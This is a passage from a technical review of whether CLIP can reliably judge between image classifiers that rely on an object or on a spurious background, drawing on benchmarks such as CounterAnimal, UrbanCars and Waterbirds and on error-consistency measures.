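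The researchers also ran an experiment on coloured digits, replacing the text encoder with exact codes for the digit and the colour to check whether poor language understanding was the cause. In the two-class version, they varied how often each cue agreed with the label, then tested the models on mostly reversed colours.

| Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Contrastive training | Ordinary training |
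|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.87% | 80.22% |
| 90% | 90% | 50.08% | 50.13% |
| 75% | 90% | 16.42% | 17.14% |

The two methods performed almost identically, partly because exact codes reduce the contrastive loss to classifying the digit and the colour separately. The differences between rows are more informative. Accuracy falls to one half when the cues are equally reliable, and far below that when the colour is more reliable than the digit. At moderate correlations, a shortcut can therefore influence a model without reversing most of its answers.

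### Do larger models rely less on backgrounds?

In the theorem, a larger training set only brings the encoders closer to the covariances in the data, which include the shortcut. Real networks might do better, because a large network can learn finer details of the object and a large dataset contains more exceptions to the shortcut in absolute terms. The table compares drops in accuracy, in percentage points, from CounterAnimal's easy photographs to its hard ones.

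| Training data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 20.94 | 17.59 | – |
| LAION-2B | 20.00 | 15.96 | 12.61 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 16.52 | 15.10 | – |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 16.12 | 9.39 | – |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 14.42 | 10.22 | – |
| DFN-5B (filtered) | – | – | 9.42 |

The drop shrinks as the models grow. The largest model trained on LAION-2B, a ViT-bigG/14, lost 10.61 points, about half as much as the ViT-B/16. Filtering also helps, but moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs, reduces the drop by less than two points.

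But a smaller drop in accuracy needn't mean that a model relies less on the background, because larger models make fewer mistakes on both groups of photographs. The error rate of the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B rises from 26.8% on the easy photographs to 46.8% on the hard ones, a factor of 1.75. For the ViT-bigG/14, it rises from 12.4% to 23.0%, a factor of 1.85. For the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, the factor is 1.88. By this measure, neither size nor filtering has reduced the effect of the hard photographs. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under a different adjustment, which compares each model's accuracy on the hard photographs with the accuracy predicted from its results on the easy ones.

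For a selector, accuracy on the hard photographs matters more than the size of the drop. This accuracy rises from 53.18% for the ViT-B/16 to 76.96% for the ViT-bigG/14, so the larger model's votes should be correct more often, even if the background affects both models in the same proportion.

Qu and Xie found that increasing model size helped little. Across four models trained on LAION-400M, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon pairings narrowed only from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

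Agarwal and colleagues redrew the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs in COVAR and found similar results. They conclude that size alone doesn't make CLIP robust and that carefully filtered data reduce its reliance on the background. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The table converts their figures into shares of all images.

| Encoder | Training data | Background-driven errors, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors, object also shrunk |
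|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 10.4% | 38.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 6.0% | 18.2% |

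Among the LAION-2B models, size makes almost no difference on the new backgrounds and a small difference when the object is also shrunk. The ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp's filtered data make slightly fewer background-driven errors, but the ViT-B/32 makes clearly more. The ViT-B/32 also takes slightly larger images than its OpenAI counterpart (256 pixels wide instead of 224), so the data may not be the only cause. It is still an exception to any general claim that filtering reduces background reliance.

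Filtering could even strengthen some shortcuts. LAION-400M contains only pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as well matched. If that model relied on snow to recognise polar bears, it would give a lower score to a polar bear on grass, and the filter would be more likely to remove photographs that help a new model learn to tell the bear from the snow.

### A comparison of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It tested 194 public models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 24 sources of training data, on three zero-shot tasks. ImageNet measured general recognition. CelebA measured whether gender affected judgements of hair colour. UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures, tested whether models could tell urban types of car (such as compacts) from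 country types (such as pickups). UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the urban or country background and the urban or country object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

They calculated the rank correlation between each model property and the model's score across all 194 models. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
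|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Size predicts ImageNet accuracy well but barely predicts accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars. With a different set of prompts, the UrbanCars figure for size rose to 0.19, which is still low.

Bigger models in a collection like this often use newer data and methods, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. ImageNet accuracy improved with size in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.63 points on average. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

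The UrbanCars average combines very different results. The 26 comparisons are all the possible pairs within 11 sets of matched models, so some models are counted more than once. In all five sets from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by up to 32 points. In the other six sets, the largest did better in four, the same in one, and 45.6 points worse in one. Scores also fluctuate within sets. From smallest to largest, the LAION-2B models score 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. The results seem to reflect large differences between individual models that size doesn't explain, more than a general harm from size.

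Sarridis and colleagues credit filtering with gains of up to 25 points, based on UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% and models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. That attribution is doubtful because DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the method behind DFN-2B, and models trained on DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%. Most of the 25 points may therefore come from the added step or from differences between the models. DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B come from the same project, and models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, however, the DataComp models averaged 81.1% and the CommonPool models 52.7%. These averages also mix models of different sizes, so they are weak evidence for or against filtering.

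### Why the benchmarks disagree

Some of these conflicts arise because the benchmarks measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that more data alone didn't help, whereas Sarridis and colleagues found that the amount of data was the most reliable predictor of robustness. But the 194 models include some trained on only 13 million pairs, which classify just 3.8% of ImageNet correctly. Within the CommonPool family, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rises from 21.2% with 13 million pairs to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with about a billion, then levels off at 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Wang and colleagues compared only collections of 400 million pairs or more, by which point most of the gain may already have happened.

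The disagreement about size has a similar explanation. When Sarridis and colleagues split UrbanCars by type of conflict, model size had a rank correlation of 0.49 with accuracy on cars where only the background was misleading. The correlation fell to 0.25 when only the accompanying object was misleading, and to 0.16 when both were. CounterAnimal varies only the background, so it tests the kind of conflict on which larger models do better. Worst-group accuracy also falls when a model prefers one answer, such as "country car", even if it ignores the shortcuts.

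COVAR's measure isolates the background more directly, but it relies on a heat map to assign each error to a cause. How the two ViT-B/32 models compare depends on the measure. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found worst-group accuracies of 29.6% for OpenAI's version and 70.4% for a DataComp version, so the DataComp version looks far more robust. On COVAR, however, it makes more background-driven errors than OpenAI's. On CounterAnimal, the two models' accuracy drops are nearly equal, at 22.22 points for DataComp and 23.51 for OpenAI.

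Someone choosing a selector therefore can't rely on its size, its ImageNet score or the reputation of its training data. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested score between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%. Only the first two exceed the 50% threshold that guarantees the right choice between perfect candidates.

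## Do CLIP and the classifiers it judges make the same mistakes?

CLIP and ordinary classifiers share some shortcuts, mainly those based on patterns common in the world, such as water behind waterbirds. They are much less likely to share a shortcut that exists only in one classifier's training data. Most of the evidence shows that CLIP and the classifiers do worse on the same groups of images, but it seldom shows whether they give the same wrong answer to the same image.

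A shared shortcut pushes both models towards the same wrong label, whereas a shared error is any image that both models get wrong. If a photograph of a gull is badly blurred, CLIP and a candidate classifier may both mislabel it without either relying on the background. Two models can also share the water shortcut and still fail on different images, for example if one relies on the water when the bird is small and the other when the bird is an unusual colour.

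### ImageNet classifiers on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet classifiers on CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs they had used a CLIP model to sort by easy and hard backgrounds. All 15 did worse on the hard photographs. Their accuracy fell by between 7.65 points for ConvNeXt-L, a recent convolutional network, and 20.31 points for AlexNet, a much older one. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 dropped 9.99 points, from 84.97% to 74.98%, while OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture dropped 16.52 points. The researchers conclude that the dataset captures shortcuts "unique to CLIP configurations".

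That conclusion is too strong, since a shortcut unique to CLIP wouldn't lower an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by ten points. The size of ImageNet's advantage also depends on which models are compared. The table pairs models that have similar accuracy on the easy photographs.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet classifier | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | VGG-11 | 73.37% | 56.12% |
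| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | ViT-B/32 | 79.84% | 64.36% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | ViT-B/16 | 84.97% | 74.98% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.12% | 81.47% |

The ImageNet classifier has a clear advantage in the third pair, a small one in the fourth and almost none in the first two. Other pairings favour ImageNet classifiers more. For example, the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B starts level with VGG-11 but ends three points below it. However, a CLIP model has the smallest drop of all, 6.56 points. It is a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B with larger input images.

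The two ViT-B/16 models look even more alike when we compare their error rates. The ImageNet model's error rate rises from 15.0% on the easy photographs to 25.0% on the hard ones, a factor of 1.66. The rate for OpenAI's CLIP rises from 26.9% to 43.4%, a factor of 1.61. Both rates rise in about the same proportion, and CLIP loses more percentage points of accuracy because its error rate is higher to begin with.

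Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the photographs, which also puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Any quirk that other CLIP models share with that model counts against them but not against ImageNet classifiers. One such quirk is sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, which ImageNet classifiers can't have because they take no prompt. When Wang and colleagues averaged over OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, the drop for the model used to choose the photographs shrank from 30.18 points to 23.46.

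### Choosing the photographs with an ImageNet classifier

To control for this bias, Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the resulting dataset CounterAnimal-I. If each kind of model had its own shortcuts, CLIP should do well on photographs chosen for an ImageNet model's failures, and ImageNet classifiers should do well on the original dataset.

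The table gives average drops from the easy to the hard photographs, leaving out the two models that chose them.

| Models | Photographs chosen with CLIP | Photographs chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 CLIP models | 16.6 points | 15.5 points |
| 14 ImageNet classifiers | 13.9 points | 21.5 points |

CLIP models lose almost as much accuracy on backgrounds that are hard for an ImageNet classifier as on backgrounds that are hard for CLIP. Changing the model that selects the photographs makes a large difference only to the accuracy of the ImageNet classifiers. This suggests that much of the difficulty is common to both kinds of model, and that ImageNet classifiers have some additional weaknesses.

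Wang and colleagues interpret the control differently, stressing that CLIP is the more robust of the two on CounterAnimal-I and that the two procedures selected different backgrounds. Of the nine animals whose backgrounds they list, only two have the same hard background in both datasets (trees for vultures and shrubs for common iguanas), but eight have the same easy background. Bramblings, for example, are easiest on grass for both models, but hardest against the sky for CLIP and on water for ResNet-50.

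The easy background matters more than the hard one for identifying a shared shortcut, because it suggests which background each model associates with the animal. If both models associate grass with bramblings, both may tend to label other birds on grass as bramblings. The hard background is the one with the lowest score, and with little more than a hundred photographs per group, chance could easily change which one that is.

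These results don't measure the shared shortcut itself. More than half of the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 remained when Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, so backgrounds may explain only part of the loss shared by CLIP and ImageNet classifiers. The accuracies also don't show which wrong animals the models predicted.

### Finding shortcuts in a classifier's weights

Another approach is to find a cue that misleads one classifier, then see whether it misleads others. Păduraru and colleagues did this with a method called BEE, short for "Bridging Explainability and Embeddings". It uses the fact that CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a phrase can be compared directly with a classifier's weights. It has five steps:

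1. Attach a linear layer to CLIP's image encoder, with one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. Set each vector to the text embedding of the class name, so that the layer starts out as a zero-shot classifier.
2. Train the layer on the dataset's labels while leaving the encoder unchanged. The weights move towards whatever predicts the labels, including shortcuts.
3. Caption the training images automatically and extract phrases from the captions. Remove phrases that refer to any of the classes, using WordNet (a database of how words are related) and, for the smaller datasets, a language model.
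4. Score each remaining phrase $c$ for each class:

$$s_{k}(c)=w_k\cdot \text{text}(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot\text{text}(c)$$

5. Rank the phrases and keep those before the point where the curve of scores bends away most from a straight line.

A high score means the phrase lies much closer to one class than to the class it matches least. For the ImageNet class "crossword", the top phrases include "man reading a newspaper" and "crochet squares". The method doesn't need images that break the pattern, which is useful when the training data contain none.

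The score is a weak guide to where a shortcut came from because it uses the final weights rather than how much they changed during training. "Firemen" is probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's text space before any training on ImageNet, so it could score highly even if the ImageNet labels added nothing. Subtracting the score computed with the starting weights would show how much training contributed.

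### Firemen and peafowl

To test the cues, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of an object alone and 1,000 of the same kind of object with the cue. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. They describe the classifier as CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, but it appears to be the linear layer from BEE, trained on the output of OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

| Object | Added cue | Accuracy, object alone | Accuracy, with cue | Answers naming the class the cue suggests |
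|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

None of the pictures contained the class that the cue suggested. In the first test, nearly 99% of the mistakes were "fire truck", which is strong evidence that the firemen caused them. The other two tests are less clear. Only about 40% of the mistakes on the Bernese mountain dog were "American lobster", so the added food must have disrupted recognition in other ways, perhaps by covering part of the dog or making it smaller.

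Generated pictures can contain oddities that mislead a classifier, so the researchers ran a small test with a different image generator. With 20 pictures of each kind, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and every wrong prediction was "fire truck". They report the same result with real news photographs.

They then gave the peafowl and Bernese mountain dog pictures to more than 100 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision, a public library of vision models. Some architectures have two published sets of weights, labeled "older" and "newer" in the table.

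| Classifier | Peafowl: alone → with firemen | Bernese mountain dog: alone → with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 | 100.0% → 5.3% | 99.8% → 10.6% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% → 4.6% | 96.2% → 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 100.0% → 30.1% | 73.9% → 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 100.0% → 80.1% | 99.7% → 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% → 55.9% | 95.3% → 76.0% |
| Linear layer on SWAG ViT-L/16 | 100.0% → 97.4% | 100.0% → 72.5% |

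The firemen reduced accuracy in every classifier, including many trained without CLIP. The drop varied widely, even between models trained on the same photographs. For all 24 architectures with two sets of weights, the newer set did better, raising average accuracy with firemen from about 48% to 84%. Two candidate classifiers trained on the same data could therefore rely on a shortcut in it to very different degrees.

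Păduraru and colleagues report only accuracy for the torchvision classifiers, not which wrong class each one chose, so it is unclear whether ResNet-50 answered "fire truck" on the 70% of pictures it got wrong. The results show that the same pictures mislead CLIP's linear layer and other classifiers, but they show which wrong class was chosen only for the linear layer.

### Did the shortcut come from ImageNet or from CLIP?

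Păduraru and colleagues think shortcuts like this one come more from the dataset used for the final training than from the pretrained model, though they acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two. Their main argument is that the cues also mislead classifiers unrelated to CLIP. In ImageNet, firefighters often appear with fire trucks, so any classifier trained on it can learn the connection.

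This shows that a model can learn the shortcut from ImageNet alone, but CLIP could already have learned it from its own training data. Firefighters also appear with fire trucks in news photographs and on fire departments' websites, which are the kind of material CLIP learned from.

The last row of the table suggests that the pretrained encoder matters. The classifier in that row is a linear layer trained on ImageNet labels on top of a SWAG encoder, much like the CLIP classifier. SWAG is a family of encoders that Meta trained to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs. With firemen in the picture, the SWAG classifier scored 97.4% and the CLIP classifier scored 5.3%. Both used the same ImageNet labels, so the labels can't be the only cause of the difference. But the comparison is unfair to CLIP, because the researchers found the cue by searching the CLIP layer for weaknesses and didn't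 search SWAG. Each encoder may have bad cues that the other lacks.

Giving the same pictures to zero-shot CLIP, which was never trained on ImageNet labels, would settle the question. If it recognised the peafowl, the linear layer must have learned the shortcut from ImageNet, and CLIP could be trusted to reject a candidate that had learned it too. If it labelled them "fire truck", CLIP would share the shortcut and would support that candidate. The published comparisons on these pictures don't include zero-shot CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found that zero-shot matching resists spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, which makes it somewhat more likely that CLIP would recognise the peafowl.

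### Measuring shared errors

The standard measure of whether two models fail on the same images is *error consistency*. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, credit it to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues that compared image classifiers with people. It starts from the share of images on which the two models are both right or both wrong, called the observed agreement. Accurate models will agree often in this sense even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$,

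$$\text{expected}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}$$

A value of 0 means that the models' errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy and are both right or both wrong on 80% of images. The expected agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so

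$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

Their errors overlap considerably more than chance would produce, although an agreement of 80% between two models with 80% accuracy might look unremarkable.

Error consistency only records whether each answer is right, so it counts two models as agreeing when one labels a peafowl a fire truck and the other labels it a turkey. Goel and colleagues propose CAPA, which counts agreement only when the models give the same answer and also takes their probabilities into account. With two classes, two wrong answers must be the same, so CAPA reduces to error consistency if it is given only the models' final answers.

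For a selector choosing between a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier, error consistency has a simple relationship to the vote. Take the Waterbirds test set, in which half the images are conflict images. Let $m$ be the selector's accuracy on the ordinary images and $q$ its agreement rate, which here is its accuracy on the conflict images. The background classifier is right on every ordinary image and wrong on every conflict image, so the selector matches it in correctness on a share $m$ of the first half and $1-q$ of the second. The expected agreement is one half whatever the selector's accuracy, because the background classifier is right exactly half the time. Therefore

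$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac12 m+\tfrac12(1-q)-\tfrac12}{\tfrac12}=m-q$$

Error consistency with the background classifier equals the accuracy the selector loses on conflict images. The vote is wrong when $q$ falls below one half, that is, when $\kappa$ exceeds $m-\tfrac12$.

OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 shares errors with the background classifier but still votes for the bird classifier. With $m=0.947$ and $q=0.566$, its error consistency ($\kappa$) with the background classifier is 0.381. If $m$ stayed the same, $\kappa$ would have to exceed 0.447 to reverse the choice. Its $\kappa$ with the bird classifier is zero because that classifier makes no errors, so using the higher $\kappa$ to infer which candidate the selector supports would give the wrong answer here.

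### What studies of correlated errors have found

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that models should make similar mistakes if they work in similar ways, which would make error consistency an indirect test of whether two models use the same cues. Goel and colleagues add that a 2021 follow-up found an early trend toward more humanlike mistakes in image models trained on more data. This is mildly encouraging for CLIP as a selector, since a person would seldom mistake a duck for a landbird because of the trees behind it. But a model could become more like people and still resemble ordinary classifiers just as much. To judge a selector, we need to compare its mistakes with those of the particular candidates, on the images where they disagree.

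*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

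Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared a base architecture. On the larger leaderboard, each factor was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Choosing a selector from a different developer may therefore reduce shared errors somewhat, but choosing a more capable one could increase them.

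The random baseline probably makes the overlap look larger than it should, because wrong options aren't equally tempting. If one of the three attracted 60% of the wrong answers and the others 20% each, two unrelated models would agree on 44% of their joint mistakes ($0.6^2+0.2^2+0.2^2$). If one attracted about 75%, that alone would explain the full 60% agreement. The differences between companies and architectures are harder to explain this way, because all the models answered the same questions.

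Goel and colleagues also used CAPA to compare 130 language models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They checked whether harder questions could explain this, but mistakes were only slightly more alike on those questions. When nine language models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer itself.

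There is the same risk when CLIP votes for a classifier that relies on the background, but the rates of shared errors measured in language models may not apply. Language models from different companies learn from heavily overlapping text with similar training methods. CLIP and a classifier trained on a few thousand labelled bird images have much less in common, so they might share fewer errors.

### Hard images or a common cue?

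A positive $\kappa$ doesn't show that two models use the same shortcut. Here are two ways to get the earlier value of 0.375 from 100 images with two classes.

In one case, 60 of 100 images are clear, and both models get them right. The other 40 are so dark or blurred that each model guesses independently. On average, both guess right on 10 of these, both guess wrong on 10, and exactly one is right on 20. Each model is therefore right on 80 of the 100 images, and the two are both right or both wrong on 80.

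In the other case, 10 images show ducks in forests, and both models get them wrong because they classify them by the forest background. Each model also makes 10 mistakes of its own on different images. Each is again right on 80 images, and the two are both right or both wrong on 80. $\kappa$ is therefore the same in both cases, although the models share a shortcut only in this one.

The difference matters for a selector because guessing on hard images only moves $q$ towards one half, while relying on the background can lower it below one half.

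Error consistency can also miss a real effect that the two models share. On CounterAnimal, accuracy drops 10 points between the easy and hard photographs for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 and 16.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. If the two groups of photographs were the same size and the models' errors were unrelated within each group, pooling all the photographs would give a $\kappa$ of only about 0.02, even though the backgrounds in the hard group lower both models' accuracy.

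Looking at the *direction* of the errors gives a better test. Choose a cue that points to a class $s$, such as firemen for "fire truck", and add it to pictures of other objects. For each model, measure

$$\Delta=P(\text{answers } s\mid \text{cue added})-P(\text{answers } s\mid \text{control added})$$

As in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, the control is an equally disruptive edit that doesn't suggest the wrong answer, but here only answers naming $s$ count. Adding chefs would be a reasonable control for adding firemen, since both edits put several people in uniform beside the bird. If the pictures have only become harder, the models will make more mistakes of every kind, and $\Delta$ will be near zero. If $\Delta$ is large for both the selector and the candidate, they share the shortcut.

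When there are only two classes, every mistake on a waterbird in a forest is "landbird", whether the forest or a blur caused it. This makes it especially important to test the same bird on a plain background as a control, which shows whether the forest caused the mistake.

Păduraru and colleagues' peafowl test comes close to this for CLIP's linear layer, whose "fire truck" answers rose from 0.0% to 93.4%. It lacks the control, but the effect is so large that a control would probably change little. Running the same measurement on zero-shot CLIP and on ResNet-50 would directly test whether a selector and a candidate share a shortcut.

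### How sharing depends on the cue and the classifier

Two factors seem likely to affect whether the selector and the candidate share a shortcut: whether the cue is common in the world or specific to one dataset, and whether the candidate uses the selector's encoder. The table lists the expected result for each combination and how far researchers have tested it.

| Cue | Candidate trained from scratch | Candidate trained on the selector's encoder |
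|---|---|---|
| Common in the world, such as water behind waterbirds | Shared. Tested for groups of images, inferred for individual ones. | Shared. Tested for groups of images, inferred for individual ones. |
| Peculiar to one dataset, such as a coloured background for each class | Not shared. Inferred. | Not shared, unless someone also trains the selector on that dataset. Tested. |

The best evidence on candidates that use the selector's encoder comes from another experiment by Păduraru and colleagues. They removed every exception from the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets, so the background always matched the bird and gender always matched hair colour. They then trained a linear layer on CLIP's ViT-L/14 for each dataset. Elsewhere in the paper they report zero-shot results for the same encoder, so we can compare worst-group accuracies.

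| Dataset | Shortcut | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear layer on the same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 35.2% | 43.2% |
| CelebA | gender | 72.8% | 9.6% |

On Waterbirds, zero-shot CLIP and the linear layer both have a group that they mostly get wrong. On CelebA, the linear layer gets more than 90% of its worst group wrong, while zero-shot CLIP gets most of every group right. Both use the same encoder, so a shared encoder is not enough to produce a shared shortcut. If one CelebA candidate had learned hair colour perfectly and the other had learned gender, this CLIP model would agree with the hair-colour candidate on at least 72.8% of the conflict images.

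Blond hair is probably associated with women in web photographs as well as in CelebA, but CLIP hasn't learned the association strongly enough to do much harm. A cue's presence on the web makes a shared shortcut possible, but researchers still need to test whether the selector learned it.

Coloured backgrounds are a clearer example of an artefact. Changing the colours in ColoredCOCO barely affected CLIP, but the same encoders came to depend on colour after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on the dataset's class labels. Dreyer and colleagues' melanoma classifier learned to use a red tint, which is probably a similar case, although they didn't report whether the zero-shot version ignored it.

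The expectation for artefacts and candidates trained from scratch is an inference from these results. A network trained from scratch learns only from its training images, so it should learn the artefact at least as readily as a pretrained one, while CLIP should not have learned it. The exception is an artefact that also means something on the web, such as a museum card printed with the class name, which CLIP can read.

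For cues common in the world, the evidence on candidates trained without CLIP's encoder comes from CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I. CLIP and ImageNet classifiers both lose accuracy on these datasets, whichever kind of model was used to choose the photographs. Part of that loss may be unrelated to backgrounds. Direct evidence that the models make the same mistakes would require recording each model's wrong answers on the same images, as in the test with firemen and chefs.

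Sharing an encoder could still make the selector and candidate fail on the same images. If CLIP's encoder discards the detail that distinguishes two birds, no layer trained on its output can recover it, so both will probably get those photographs wrong. A layer that starts from the embeddings of the class names, as in BEE, makes exactly the same mistakes as zero-shot CLIP before its first training step. Training on images without exceptions to the link between bird and background then does little to reduce its reliance on the background. These are inferences, though they fit Kim and colleagues' finding that language models with the same architecture share more wrong answers.

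A selector with a different encoder should therefore help with errors that come from the encoder, such as missing detail. It helps much less when a background often appears with an object in the real world, because a different model trained on similar web photographs may well have learned the same association.

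## How have pretrained models done when asked to judge?

Searches of the literature on disagreement training, label-free model selection and concept extrapolation (how a learned concept should extend to unfamiliar cases) found no experiment in which CLIP or a multimodal language model chose between classifiers that had learned different concepts. The claim that a shared shortcut can reverse a selector's choice therefore rests on indirect evidence from how pretrained models label conflict images and how they perform on tasks that resemble selection. In those tasks, CLIP's scores for bird parts also contain information about the background. Multimodal language models often give wrong answers when an image contains a misleading cue, though a general warning about such cues helps.

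### The missing experiment

The methods that produce candidates usually leave the choice to a person. Lee and colleagues point out that with DivDis, that person may need to label only one conflict image. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem, where the shortcut matches the label in every training image. Its method also learns a set of concepts instead of just one.

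If a selector labelled that single image in place of the person, the choice would be exactly as reliable as its answer.

Estimates of the agreement rate, $q$, from published accuracies come close to a direct test, but they leave out the mistakes that CLIP shares with the candidates. If CLIP and the bird classifier both mislabel a gull with unusual plumage in the same way, CLIP votes for the bird classifier. Separate accuracies don't measure how often this happens. A direct test would train two candidates on Waterbirds-CC, let CLIP vote on the images where they differ, and check the winner against the true labels. The dataset, the training method and the CLIP models all exist, so the experiment should take little new work.

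Some of the indirect evidence favours CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues found that larger CLIP models were better than smaller ones at separating a class from both misleading and unrelated images. Zero-shot matching also resisted visual shortcuts better than linear classifiers did, which is encouraging if the candidates are linear classifiers. But CLIP could resist a shortcut better than a candidate does and still not get most conflict images right.

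### Finding the background in CLIP's scores for a bird

*Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (Kim, Wang and Qiu, 2024) tests whether CLIP can describe a bird without also describing its surroundings. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an image for a list of concepts, such as a black wing or a cone-shaped bill, and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If every concept concerns the bird, the background should not affect the prediction.

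In the CLIP version, the score for concept $i$ is the projection of the image embedding $h(x)$ onto the text embedding $C_i$ of the concept's name:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{\langle h(x),C_i\rangle}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}$$

Kim and colleagues scored the Waterbirds images for 112 concepts, all about the bird's appearance. They then trained a second classifier to predict from these scores whether the background was land or water. For comparison, they did the same with a standard ResNet-50 and with a concept model trained on human annotations.

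| Input to the second classifier | Accuracy at identifying the background |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.1% |
| CLIP's scores for 112 bird concepts | 72.8% |
| Bird concepts learned from human annotations | 53.0% |
| Guessing | 50% |

CLIP's scores for wings and bills contain a good deal of information about the background. Kim and colleagues give two possible reasons. CLIP may have learned to associate waterbird features with water because the two appear together in its training images. The other possible reason is that CLIP's scores are continuous, whereas the annotations are only yes or no.

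The second explanation could account for much of the result. Suppose the embedding contains a background component $\beta u$, where $\beta$ is positive for water and negative for land. Each score then includes the amount

$$\beta\,\frac{\langle u,C_i\rangle}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}$$

This may be far too small to change whether CLIP classifies a wing as black. But a classifier that receives all 112 scores can detect the background by weighting these small amounts and adding them up. Rounding each CLIP score to yes or no and repeating the test would help separate the two explanations.

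The human comparison also makes people look slightly better than it should, because the annotators never saw the backgrounds they are credited with ignoring. Their annotations came with the original bird photographs, before anyone pasted the birds onto new scenes. The network trained on those annotations did see the new backgrounds, though, and its output still contained almost no information about them.

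This test differs from selection because it uses a classifier trained to detect the background from the scores. A selector compares an image with two class descriptions and isn't trained to add up faint traces of water. The 72.8% shows that the scores contain information about the background, but that figure can't be converted into a value of $q$.

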